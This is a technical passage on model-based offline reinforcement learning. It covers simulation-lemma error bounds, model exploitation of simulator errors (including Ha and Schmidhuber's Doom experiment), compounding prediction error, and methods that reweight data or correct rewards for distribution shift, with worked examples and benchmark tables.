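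$$\left|J_{\hat T}(\pi) - J_T(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It enters twice because an error can occur on any of those steps and can lose all the reward that would have followed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error can occur on about ten steps, and each error can lose up to ten units of return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an error in the predicted reward is milder. It changes the return only by its own size on each step, so the horizon enters once.

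Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. It charges the simulator for misplacing another $\varepsilon/2$ of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. They tracked how much of the two distributions still overlaps, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ after $t$ steps, and derived the limit

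$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

No smaller bound is possible. In their example, the real system stays forever in a state that earns a reward of 1 per step, while the simulated system has, at each step, a probability of $\varepsilon/2$ of moving permanently to a state that earns nothing. For an L1 error of 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
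|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

With a discount of 0.999 and a simulator that misplaces only half a percent of probability per step, the standard bound on the error is five times the largest possible return, which makes it useless. The better bound is below the largest possible return, but it still allows an error of 83% of that return.

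### Ross and Bagnell's bound for a simulator fitted once

The lemma compares one controller in two systems. Lost performance is a comparison of two controllers in the real system: the controller $\hat\pi$ that came out of training, and some other controller $\pi'$ that we might have had. The usual way to get from one to the other is to split the loss into three differences:

$$\begin{aligned} J_T(\pi') - J_T(\hat\pi) ={}& \left[J_T(\pi') - J_{\hat T}(\pi')\right] + \left[J_{\hat T}(\pi') - J_{\hat T}(\hat\pi)\right] \\ &+ \left[J_{\hat T}(\hat\pi) - J_T(\hat\pi)\right]. \end{aligned}$$

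The middle bracket is zero or negative if training found the controller that performs best in the simulator. Otherwise it is the training shortfall, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, which can be large even in a perfect simulator if the critic's value estimates are poor. The outer brackets are simulation errors. Performance suffers when the simulator underestimates the performance of the good controller or overestimates that of the trained one.

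We could now apply the lemma to each outer bracket, but its $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all state-action pairs. Offline, nobody knows that number. In a pair that the recording lacks, the L1 error can be anything up to 2, the largest possible. Ross and Bagnell therefore use the average error on the recorded distribution, $\bar\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{d^D}\|T - \hat T\|_1$, and pay for the difference between that distribution and the one each controller visits. They work with costs. Written for rewards, their Theorem 3.1 is

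$$J_T(\pi') - J_T(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{c^{\hat\pi} + c^{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\bar\varepsilon, \qquad H = \frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R$ is the range of the reward or cost on one step, and

$$c^\pi = \sup_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi_T(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

is the largest density ratio between the controller's real visits and the recording. The proof needs little beyond the twin formula. Each simulation error is at most $H/2$ times the average L1 error over the controller's real visits, and that average is at most $c^\pi$ times the average over the recording.

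The coefficient $c^{\pi'}$ measures how poorly the recording covers the controller we compare with. It is unavoidable, because no method is guaranteed to match a controller that mostly visits states with hardly any data. It is small if we only want to do as well as controllers close to the behaviour policy.

The coefficient $c^{\hat\pi}$ belongs to the controller that training produces. That controller depends on the fitted simulator, errors included, so nobody can know its coefficient before training, and a guarantee given in advance has to allow for the worst controller that training might return. Ross and Bagnell expect something near this worst case to happen in practice: where data are scarce the model may badly underestimate the cost, and a low predicted cost attracts the controller. If the data come from running a single base controller, $c^{\hat\pi}$ can be infinite and the new controller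 arbitrarily worse than the base controller. Uniform sampling of all states and actions is often the best protection, but the coefficient can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs. (Their iterative method, which also collects data with the trained controllers, removes $c^{\hat\pi}$ from the bound.)

The guarantee can become useless when one coefficient is large. Suppose that the discount is 0.9 and the cost range is 1, so $H$ is 90. Suppose also that training solves the simulated problem perfectly and that the average L1 error is 0.01. If both coefficients are 2, the loss is at most $2 \times 90 \times 0.01 = 1.8$, which is a useful bound because total costs can differ by as much as 10. If the obtained controller has a coefficient of 50 and the other stays at 2, the bound is $26 \times 0.9 = 23.4$, which is more than the largest possible loss and so rules nothing out. A coefficient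 of 50 is realistic, since a controller reaches it by spending half its time on state-action pairs that make up 1% of the recording.

An average L1 error of 0.01 is also hard to achieve. If the simulator predicts a normal distribution with the correct variance, its mean can be off by only about an eightieth of the noise's standard deviation. Engineers can't measure the L1 error from recorded transitions, because these are only samples from the true distributions. Ross and Bagnell bound it by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that maximum likelihood minimises. This bound guarantees an error of 0.01 only if the divergence is at most 0.00005. If the model class can't represent the true dynamics, some error remains however much data is used, and the coefficients multiply that error too.

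### Why optimisation selects for errors

The bound allows for a bad outcome without showing that it is likely, but selecting the controller with the highest simulated score makes it likely. Suppose that ten controllers are equally good, and that the simulator scores each with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each controller's score is correct on average, but the highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.54 above the true value. This overestimate is due to luck, and it grows as training compares more controllers, reaching about 3.24 with a thousand.

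If all the controllers are equally good, this only means that the chosen one performs worse than predicted. It lowers performance when the simulator's errors are larger for some controllers than for others, as they are under covariate shift. Suppose one controller has a true return 1 higher than each of nine others. It stays within the recorded data, where the simulator's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other nine go where there is little data, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. In about four cases out of five, one of the nine gets the highest score and the engineer ends up with a worse controller, and with a thousand such controllers instead of nine, this is practically certain.

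These figures only illustrate the effect, because reinforcement learning improves one controller in small steps rather than scoring independent candidates, and similar controllers share much of their error. But each step goes in the direction that raises the simulated return, where a gain that exists only because of a prediction error looks the same as a real one. Gaining simulated reward through such errors is called model exploitation.

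*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two transition functions as exploitable if one controller has a higher return than another under the first function but a lower return under the second. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable when the set of controllers is rich enough, such as the set of all controllers that choose actions at random with some probabilities. A controller's return is a smooth function of those probabilities, so unless the real and simulated returns always increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the controller raises one and lowers the other. The only exceptions are simulators that rank all controllers correctly and cases where every controller has the same return. Restricting training to nearly optimal controllers doesn't prevent exploitability.

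The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts even the smallest reversal in ranking and shows only that a misranked pair exists, which training may never encounter. The paper therefore also bounds the size of a reversal. If the L1 error is at most 0.01 everywhere and the discount is 0.9, no controller can score more than 0.43 above another in the simulator while performing more than 0.43 below it in reality. Lobel and Parr's bound gives the same figure, and at a discount of 0.99 both give about 33. A shorter horizon therefore limits the damage, but a controller trained with a low discount factor ignores distant consequences that may matter. All of these figures depend on the largest error over all state-action pairs, which can't be determined from thin data.

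Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, illustrate a large reversal with a maze. A simulated route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while the valid route takes seven. They trained maze simulators on 500 recorded transitions each, and those for a 10-by-10 maze predicted about 88% of all transitions correctly. Even at that accuracy, a single missing wall can make the best simulated route impossible in the real maze.

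### The World Models experiment

The phrase "model exploitation" became common after an experiment in Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across the room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

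Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each video frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. The second network's prediction was a mixture of several bell curves, so it could represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster shooting or holding fire. They used an evolutionary search to train the controller, a linear function with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the simulator. A temperature setting controlled the randomness of each state the simulator sampled. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one for 100 games in the real environment.

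| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game. An engineer choosing by simulated score would pick the controller trained at temperature 0.10, which is nearly perfect in the simulator but slightly worse than random play in the real game.

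At that temperature, the monsters in the simulator never shoot, whatever the player does, because there is too little randomness for the simulator to switch to the part of its prediction in which a fireball appears. The controller learned nothing about dodging, more because the simulator never produced fireballs than because the controller exploited the simulator's errors.

In the early experiments, the controller exploited errors in the simulator. In some rollouts it moved in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all, and when a fireball did begin to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute such failures mostly to covariate shift. The controller also had access to the simulator's internal memory, which a player of the real game never sees, and this gave it more ways to influence what the simulator produced next.

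Added randomness helped partly because it brought the fireballs back. It also made exploits unreliable, because a trick that needs a precise sequence of simulated states fails when those states vary randomly, whereas dodging works in many variations of the game. The randomness also made the simulated game harder than the real one, so with the randomness set to 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30 the average score fell again, which Ha and Schmidhuber attribute to the simulator becoming too difficult to learn in, though scores also varied less from game to game.

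Choosing the best temperature for this remedy requires scores from the real environment, which offline work doesn't have, and relying on simulated scores would lead to the wrong choice. Adding noise also doesn't correct systematic errors, such as a wall missing from the simulator.

### Compounding error

A rollout feeds the simulator its own predictions, so small errors can grow even without any optimisation. This growth is called compounding error. It differs from model exploitation, which can happen in a single step.

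*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard estimate of the growth. Suppose that each prediction adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, now measured as a distance between states, and that the system stretches an existing difference between two states by a factor of at most $L$ per step. After $H$ steps (here a number of steps, not Ross and Bagnell's scale factor) the error is at most

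$$\varepsilon\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}\right) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

Suppose a simulated arm gains an error of 0.1 millimetres per step. If $L = 0.9$, the total error never exceeds 1 millimetre. After 50 steps, it can reach 5 millimetres if $L = 1$ and 116 millimetres if $L = 1.1$.

The simulation lemma has no such exponential term because it measures error as the difference between predicted and true probabilities. That error stops growing once the two rollout distributions no longer overlap, and the loss can't exceed the largest possible return. However, if a system and its simulator are both deterministic, the lemma can't distinguish small errors from large ones. The L1 distance between their predictions is 2 wherever they differ, whether by a micrometre or a metre. For the fixed polynomials of the soft arm, a bound based on distances between states is far more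 informative.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction error grows over long sequences. They generated data from small linear systems whose stability they could set exactly, trained neural networks to predict one step, and then used the networks to predict long sequences from a given list of actions. In stable systems, the error settled at a constant level within a few steps. As the systems approached instability, the error grew quickly, and in unstable systems it became too large to compute. Lambert and colleagues also varied the noise, the data and the type of model, and concluded that the system's dynamics matter most. The error in stable systems settled where it did partly because the effect of the actions changed at random from one sequence to the next, which no network could have learned.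 With the actions set to zero, the error was about a hundred times smaller.

A good controller can reduce compounding error, because the relevant $L$ is that of the system with the controller running. Feedback that pulls the arm back to its target also pulls the simulated and real arms towards each other. Early in training the controller does not yet provide this feedback, and a balancing task such as keeping a pole upright on a cart is unstable until the controller works.

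Another approach avoids repeated predictions. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and directly predicts the result. It produced better value estimates and better choices of action than a one-step model. However, the recorded data is likely to cover action sequences less well than single actions. Four possible actions make 1,024 different five-step sequences, so a fixed recording will contain fewer examples of each sequence than of each action.

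### How far the bounds describe practice

Lobel and Parr's example reaches the worst case because the simulator makes the same mistake at every step, the mistake always lowers the return, and the controller can never recover from it. Real errors rarely meet all three conditions. In the exact formula, $\Delta$ can be positive at one state and negative at another, and the two cancel. $\Delta$ is zero when the simulator confuses states of equal value, however large the L1 error. And in a tracking task, the controller usually recovers from a wrong step within a few steps.

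The gap between predicted and actual returns can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned model, acts, then replans from the new real state. On a simulated two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and constant replanning, and notes that models of other tasks may be less accurate. A controller trained offline in long rollouts has neither safeguard during training.

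But the cancellation argument assumes that errors are unrelated to the controller's choices, which stops being true when the controller is optimised in the simulator. Training favours controllers for which $\Delta$ is positive at step after step, so the errors add up as they do in the worst case. In the Doom experiment, the gap at temperature 0.10 was 1,893 steps out of a possible 2,100, or 90%. Bounds of this kind are therefore too pessimistic for a controller chosen independently of the simulator, but may be about right for one that training has pushed far from the data.

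No engineer can compute $c^{\hat\pi}$ offline, so the bounds are more useful for deciding what to change than for predicting a score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that a tighter analysis of the lemma would help little, so improvements have to come from changing the simulator's training objective.

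## Shift-aware training of the simulator and the controller

Ordinary maximum likelihood fits the simulator best for the state-action pairs that the behaviour policy visited most often, but the new controller will mostly visit others. Engineers can correct for this by giving some recorded transitions more weight when they fit the simulator, or by leaving the fit unchanged and changing the reward that the controller receives in simulation.

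### Weighting the record by simulated visits

Hishinuma and Senda call the usual density ratio, $d^\pi_T/d^D$, the natural weight. Nobody can sample its numerator offline, so they use simulated visits in its place and call the result the artificial weight:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi_{\hat T}(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

The engineer has samples from both distributions, so a classifier can estimate the ratio. Suppose a logistic regression is trained to distinguish simulated pairs from an equal number of recorded ones. If it gives a pair an 0.8 probability of being simulated, that pair's weight is $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

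This looks like the wrong weight, since the simulator should be accurate where the controller will really go. But the simulation lemma has two versions, one that averages over real visits and one that averages over simulated visits. Hishinuma and Senda start from the second:

$$\begin{aligned}
\left|J_T(\pi) - J_{\hat T}(\pi)\right| &\le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_{\hat T}}\left[\,|\Delta|\,\right] \\
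&\le \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_{\hat T}}\left[\|T-\hat T\|_1\right] \\
&\le B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_{\hat T}}\left[c - h\right]} \\
&= B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\left[w\,c\right] - \mathbb{E}_{d^D}\left[w\,h\right]} \\
&\le B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\left[w\,c\right] - h_{\min}}\,.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line leaves out any cancellation between positive and negative errors. The second replaces the value function with its largest possible size, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The third uses the link between L1 distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence that Ross and Bagnell also used, with $B = \sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The divergence is $c(s,a) - h(s,a)$, where $c(s,a)$ is the simulator's expected log loss at a pair and $h(s,a)$ is the entropy of the true next state, the lowest loss any simulator could have there. The fourth line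 turns the average over simulated visits into a weighted average over the record, and the last replaces the unknown entropy with its minimum.

Only the weighted loss $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,c]$ now depends on the simulator, and the engineer can estimate it from recorded transitions:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w(s_n,a_n)\,\log \hat T(s'_n\mid s_n,a_n).$$

Because the weights depend on the simulator, the algorithm has to re-estimate them each time the simulator changes. It starts with an ordinary fit. In each round, it runs the controller in the simulator, estimates the weights by comparing these rollouts with the recorded data, and refits the simulator using those weights. The full version also calculates how each change to the simulator would change the rollouts and therefore the weights. This requires a separate function, similar to a value function, for every simulator parameter, which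 is impractical for a large neural network. A simplified version holds the weights fixed during each refit. It isn't guaranteed to converge, so the engineer has to set the number of rounds in advance.

Hishinuma and Senda also use the same bound to train a controller. The real return is at least the simulated return minus the bound on the error, so they alternate between refitting the simulator for the current controller and improving the controller in the refitted simulator. While improving the controller, they lower the reward where the simulator's estimated loss is high. Without the weights, their method is a form of MOPO.

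Large weights and errors in the estimated ratio make the fit unstable. Hishinuma and Senda therefore raise each weight to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, as Shimodaira proposed for ordinary regression. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary unweighted fit, while $\alpha = 1$ uses the full ratio, which makes the fit consistent (correct in the limit of unlimited data) but noisy. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a transition's weight of 100 shrinks to 2.5 and another's weight of 0.01 grows to 0.4, so the first transition counts about 6 times as much as the second instead of 10,000 times. This makes the fit much steadier but corrects only a small part of the shift.

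### Results on the pendulum and on simulated robots

In the pendulum test, the full weighted algorithm with $\alpha = 1$ estimated a return of −17.8, compared with a true return of −15.7 and an estimate of −80.7 from the ordinary fit. Its simulated pendulum swung upright like the real one, because the weighting directed the network's limited capacity to the motions that the controller produces. The simplified version also predicted the swing-up.

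This is a favourable case for weights, because the model was misspecified and the recorded random motions already surrounded the swing-up path. The test also evaluated a fixed controller rather than training a new one.

For training, Hishinuma and Senda used the simplified version on twelve D4RL datasets, four for each of three simulated robots, and compared $\alpha = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.2$. The simulators were ensembles of much larger networks, with seven layers of 256 units. The main loop ran only twice and its first pass was unweighted, so each simulator was refit with weights only once.

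Over the twelve datasets, the average score was 74.1 with weights and 70.5 without. All of this gain comes from one dataset, which mixes data from a mediocre controller and an expert on the two-legged robot Walker2d. The weighted version scored 108.2 on this dataset and the unweighted version 59.5, because two of the five unweighted runs produced a controller that fell over. Over the other eleven datasets, the averages were 71.0 with weights and 71.5 without.

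Hishinuma and Senda trace the gain to the robot's first move, which the unweighted simulator predicted badly. The weights emphasised similar moments in the record, and the prediction improved. But on the Walker2d data from the mediocre controller alone, weighting lowered the score from 81.7 to 60.7. The robot fell over in two of the five weighted runs and in none of the unweighted ones. They attribute this loss to the high variance of the real returns. With five runs per setting, chance could equally explain the gain.

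They concede that the method clearly improved only one of the twelve cases. They explain that the pendulum needed interpolation while the robots needed extrapolation, and that weights help only within the recorded data or slightly beyond it. They suggest that a simulator needs built-in structure to work far from that data. Network size probably mattered too, since a large network can fit all the recorded data fairly well, which makes it less necessary to favor some parts over others.

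### Weights that come from the simulator itself

Although the artificial weights depend on the simulator they are meant to correct, they are right for the first step, because real and simulated runs begin in the same states. If the simulator predicts that step correctly, the weights are also right for the second, and so on. A simulator that makes no errors along its own rollouts therefore reproduces the real runs, and the two kinds of weight are equal.

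If the first fit is bad, its errors send the rollouts to the wrong states, and the next refit may then improve predictions in states that the controller never reaches in reality. Hishinuma and Senda explain that once the algorithm has found a correct swing-up, the weights concentrate the network on it, so the network keeps predicting it. That doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find the swing-up from a poor start.

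The last step of the derivation drops the entropy term $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,h]$, even though it depends on the simulator through the weights. Minimising what remains can therefore favour a simulator that wrongly sends the controller to places where the next state is easy to predict.

Suppose that a run lasts two steps. From the start, the real system moves to a noisy state with probability 0.9 and to a quiet state with probability 0.1. The noisy state has 16 equally likely outcomes, and the quiet state has one. The exact simulator has an expected loss of 0.33 on the first step and 2.50 on the second, for a total of 2.82 (summed before rounding). Another simulator swaps the two probabilities but is otherwise exact. Its expected loss on the first step is 2.08, but it rarely visits the noisy state, so its expected loss on the second step is only 0.28. Its total is 2.36, which is lower than the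 exact simulator's.

The problem disappears if the system is equally noisy everywhere, because the dropped term is then a constant. It also disappears if the weights stay fixed during the refit, because the exact simulator then has the lowest loss whatever the weights are. The simplified version, which Hishinuma and Senda offer as a compromise for large networks, is therefore safer in this respect than the full one.

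Neither version solves the coverage problem. The fourth line of the derivation is valid only if the record contains every pair that the rollouts visit. If the rollouts spend 40% of their time outside the record, the weighted loss covers only the other 60% and the bound no longer holds. This can't be detected from the estimated weights, because the algorithm uses them only at recorded pairs, where a classifier always returns a finite number.

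### Other corrections to the fit

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, return to the natural weight and estimate it without any rollouts. They use a balance condition: every real visit to a pair is either the start of a run or the successor of another visit. If $\omega$ is the natural weight, then for any function $f$,

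$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\left[\omega(s,a)f(s,a)\right] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\left[\omega(s,a)f(s',a')\right] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\left[f(s,a)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the recorded next state and the controller picks $a'$. The formula needs only recorded transitions and starting states. Yang and colleagues use the critic as $f$ and train a network for $\omega$ until the two sides agree. They alternate between refitting the simulator with these weights and improving the controller, which a further term keeps close to the recorded actions.

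Yang and colleagues also compared Hishinuma and Senda's method with their own. On nine D4RL datasets from walking and running robots, the two did about equally well, with Hishinuma and Senda's averaging 77.6 and the newer method 76.1. On seven datasets from mazes and a robot hand, Hishinuma and Senda's averaged 1.2 and the newer method 93.7. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score to the long simulated rollouts that the older method uses to estimate its weights, since simulators of these tasks are inaccurate. However, MOPO, which uses no weights, averaged only 5.1 on the same seven datasets, so the weights may not have caused the failure.

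It also isn't clear how much the weights contributed to the success of Yang and colleagues' method. In their ablation, the version without weights scored worse, especially in the mazes, but it also fitted the simulator only once, while the full method kept refitting it. The weights they plot, for one dataset, lie between roughly 0.9 and 1.2, so the weighted fit on that dataset must have been close to the unweighted one. A single function $f$ also gives only one equation, which many sets of weights satisfy.

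The evidence for weighting is stronger when new real data keep arriving. *Adaptation Augmented Model-based Policy Optimization* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) extends MBPO in two ways. One variant weights recorded transitions by the ratio of simulated to real visits, as Hishinuma and Senda do. It estimates this ratio from one-step predictions at recorded pairs, which avoids long rollouts, and limits how large or small the weights can get.

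The other variant, feature alignment, trains the simulator's network so that recorded and simulated inputs have similar distributions in a hidden layer, in the hope that what the network learned from the recorded data will carry over to the rollouts. Too much alignment lowered performance, because the features must still distinguish inputs that lead to different next states.

Both variants learned faster than MBPO on all six simulated control tasks and had smaller compounding errors on the robot Hopper. Part of the gain came from a separate rule that trained the controller less often on uncertain simulated data, but in ablations on three of the tasks, both variants beat MBPO without this rule. The ratio is less likely to become extreme in this setting than with a fixed record, because the record grows to include what recent controllers did.

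In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) train a second network to weight each recorded transition, instead of using a density ratio. The simulator minimises the weighted log loss, and the second network adjusts the weights so that the fitted simulator predicts next states with values close to a target. This focuses the fit on reducing errors that change the return, which are the ones that matter according to the simulation lemma. The target values are deliberately low, so the method combines weighting with conservatism.

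### Correcting the reward instead

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, leave the simulator as it is and change the reward. They compare how likely a whole run $\tau$ is in the training data and in reality. The training data come from a collecting policy $\pi_c$ acting under the dynamics $\hat T$, while the real run comes from the controller $\pi$ acting under $T$. If both start from the same states, the ratio of the two probabilities is

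$$\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid \hat T,\pi_c)}{\Pr(\tau\mid T,\pi)} = \prod_t \frac{\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\;\prod_t \frac{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Luo and colleagues call the first product model bias and the second policy shift. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) caution that neither product shows that the real system has changed. The first can reflect errors in the simulator, and the second arises whenever training improves a controller. They also note that the formula is undefined where the denominator is zero. An example is a simulated run that passes through a wall, which could never happen in reality.

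To get a training objective, Luo and colleagues write the real return as an average over the training data, with each run multiplied by the inverse of this ratio. They then take the logarithm. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and applying this twice gives a lower bound for positive rewards:

$$\log J_T(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\hat T,\pi_c}\left[\sum_t \left((1-\gamma)\gamma^t\log r_t + \log\frac{T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} + \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

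The bound is very loose over long runs, because the two corrections have no discount. If together they average −0.01 per step, a run of 1,000 steps subtracts 10 from the logarithm. That multiplies the guaranteed return by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. In practice, Luo and colleagues use constant coefficients, written here as $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_p$, and train the controller on the reward

$$\tilde r = \log r + \lambda_m\log\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat T(s'\mid s,a)} + \lambda_p\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_c(a\mid s)}.$$

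With these constants the theorem no longer applies. Taking the logarithm of the reward also changes the task, since rewards of 1 and 100 now count the same as rewards of 10 and 10 (ignoring the discount). Luo and colleagues describe a variant with the plain reward, which they think may suit tasks where rewards are rare.

Averaged over simulated next states, the model term equals $-\lambda_m$ times the divergence between the simulated and true predictions, so it penalises pairs where the simulator is wrong. The true probabilities are unknown, and Luo and colleagues estimate the term with a classifier that distinguishes recorded transitions $(s,a,s')$ from simulated ones. Up to a constant, the log odds of an ideal classifier are

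$$\log\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat T(s'\mid s,a)} + \log\frac{d^D(s,a)}{d^{\text{sim}}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of pairs in the simulated data. Luo and colleagues drop the second part by assuming that pairs have the same distribution in both datasets. Under covariate shift they don't. If the simulator is perfect but a pair is ten times as common in the rollouts as in the record, the model term should be zero, yet the classifier gives $-\log 10$, or about −2.3.

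GALILEO removes this second part with another classifier for the pairs alone. SAMBO-RL makes the equivalent subtraction when it estimates the policy term but not the model term, so its model term is partly a penalty for leaving the recorded data. This penalty may well help, because the simulator is likely to be wrong on poorly covered pairs, but it isn't the correction for model bias that the theory describes.

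A penalty also only steers the controller away from bad predictions, without improving them. *MOBODY* reports a similar weakness in reward corrections for dynamics shift, where the two systems themselves differ. When the difference was large, methods such as DARA failed because their controllers learned mainly from transitions that were similar in both systems and missed high rewards elsewhere.

### The sign of the policy term

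The policy term in the lower bound pulls the controller towards the record. The bound averages over actions from the collecting policy, and for these

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_c}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_c(a\mid s)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi) \le 0.$$

The term is highest, at zero, when the controller copies the collecting policy. But when Luo and colleagues analyse its effect, they draw the actions from the current controller:

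$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_c(a\mid s)}\right] = +D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c) \ge 0.$$

The same expression is now a bonus for differing from the recorded data, and they present it as a way to let the controller depart from the behaviour policy.

Suppose the recorded actions are 80% left and 20% right, and the controller chooses each half the time. The log ratio of the controller's probability to the record's is −0.47 for left and 0.92 for right. Its average is −0.19 over the recorded actions and +0.22 over the controller's own. If the controller switches entirely to right, the average over the recorded actions falls to minus infinity and the average over the controller's own actions rises to 1.61.

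The theorem doesn't support the second version, which can exceed the quantity that the theorem bounds from below. If the simulator is perfect and every reward is 1, the logarithm of the reward is zero for every controller, but the bonus still gives a higher score to a controller that differs from the record. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the logarithm of the real return is $\log 10$, or about 2.30, but in the example a controller that always goes right collects a bonus of 1.61 per step, or 3.22 after two steps.

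The implementation is harder to classify. It applies the policy term only to recorded transitions, which make up 5% of each training batch, and applies only the model term to simulated transitions. Because the behaviour policy chose the recorded actions, the policy term is negative on average, as in the theorem, but it still pushes the controller away from the recorded data.

The reason is that the theorem's average changes with the controller, which raises it by making the recorded actions more probable, that is, by imitating them. In SAMBO-RL, however, the log ratio is added to the reward, and the critic learns it as if it were a property of the action. In the example, the critic learns to value right above left by $1.39\lambda_p$, so the controller chooses right more often. By the time it chooses right 90% of the time, the difference has grown to $3.58\lambda_p$. If the controller had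 started by choosing left 90% of the time, the term would have favoured left. The term amplifies any departure from the record that has already begun, whether or not the real reward justifies it.

Two features of the implementation limit the harm. The bonus applies directly only to recorded actions, so it favours rare actions over common ones but gives no direct reward for actions that nobody tried. Where recorded and simulated transitions overlap, the critic averages over both, and many of the simulated ones don't have the bonus.

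Other work uses the opposite sign, which pulls the policy towards the record. *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) splits the gap in return between two systems into a policy part and a dynamics part, and recommends imitating the recorded actions to reduce the policy part. Yang and colleagues' policy term has the same effect, as does DAMO, the method in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025). DAMO starts from the expected reward minus a multiple of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi_T\,\|\,d^D)$, a penalty for visiting different transitions from those in the record. It trains the same kind of transition classifier as SAMBO-RL, but correctly treats the classifier's output as a mixture of simulator error and distance from the record.

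### Benchmarks and ablations

Luo and colleagues first tested their reward on a row of grid cells where the controller moves left or right. With a simulator that overestimated returns, ordinary training found the best controller and then drifted away from it, while training with the model term stayed near the best return. In a separate test, the policy term made training converge faster when the behaviour policy was random or the opposite of the best one. But that test used the real environment, so it didn't examine the main danger of the policy term, which is that it can lead the controller away from the recorded data to where a simulator can be wrong.

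Results on D4RL allow a rough comparison of the opposite signs used in SAMBO-RL and DAMO. The table gives the average score over three robots for each type of record. MOBILE lowers value estimates where an ensemble of simulators disagrees, and its scores here are from Luo and colleagues' paper.

| Record | MOPO | MOBILE | SAMBO-RL | DAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 25.9 | 29.7 | 26.7 | 21.8 |
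| Mediocre controller | 73.1 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Training history of that controller | 83.6 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| Mediocre controller and expert | 88.8 | 112.0 | 105.0 | 108.3 |
| All twelve datasets | 67.8 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 74.1 |

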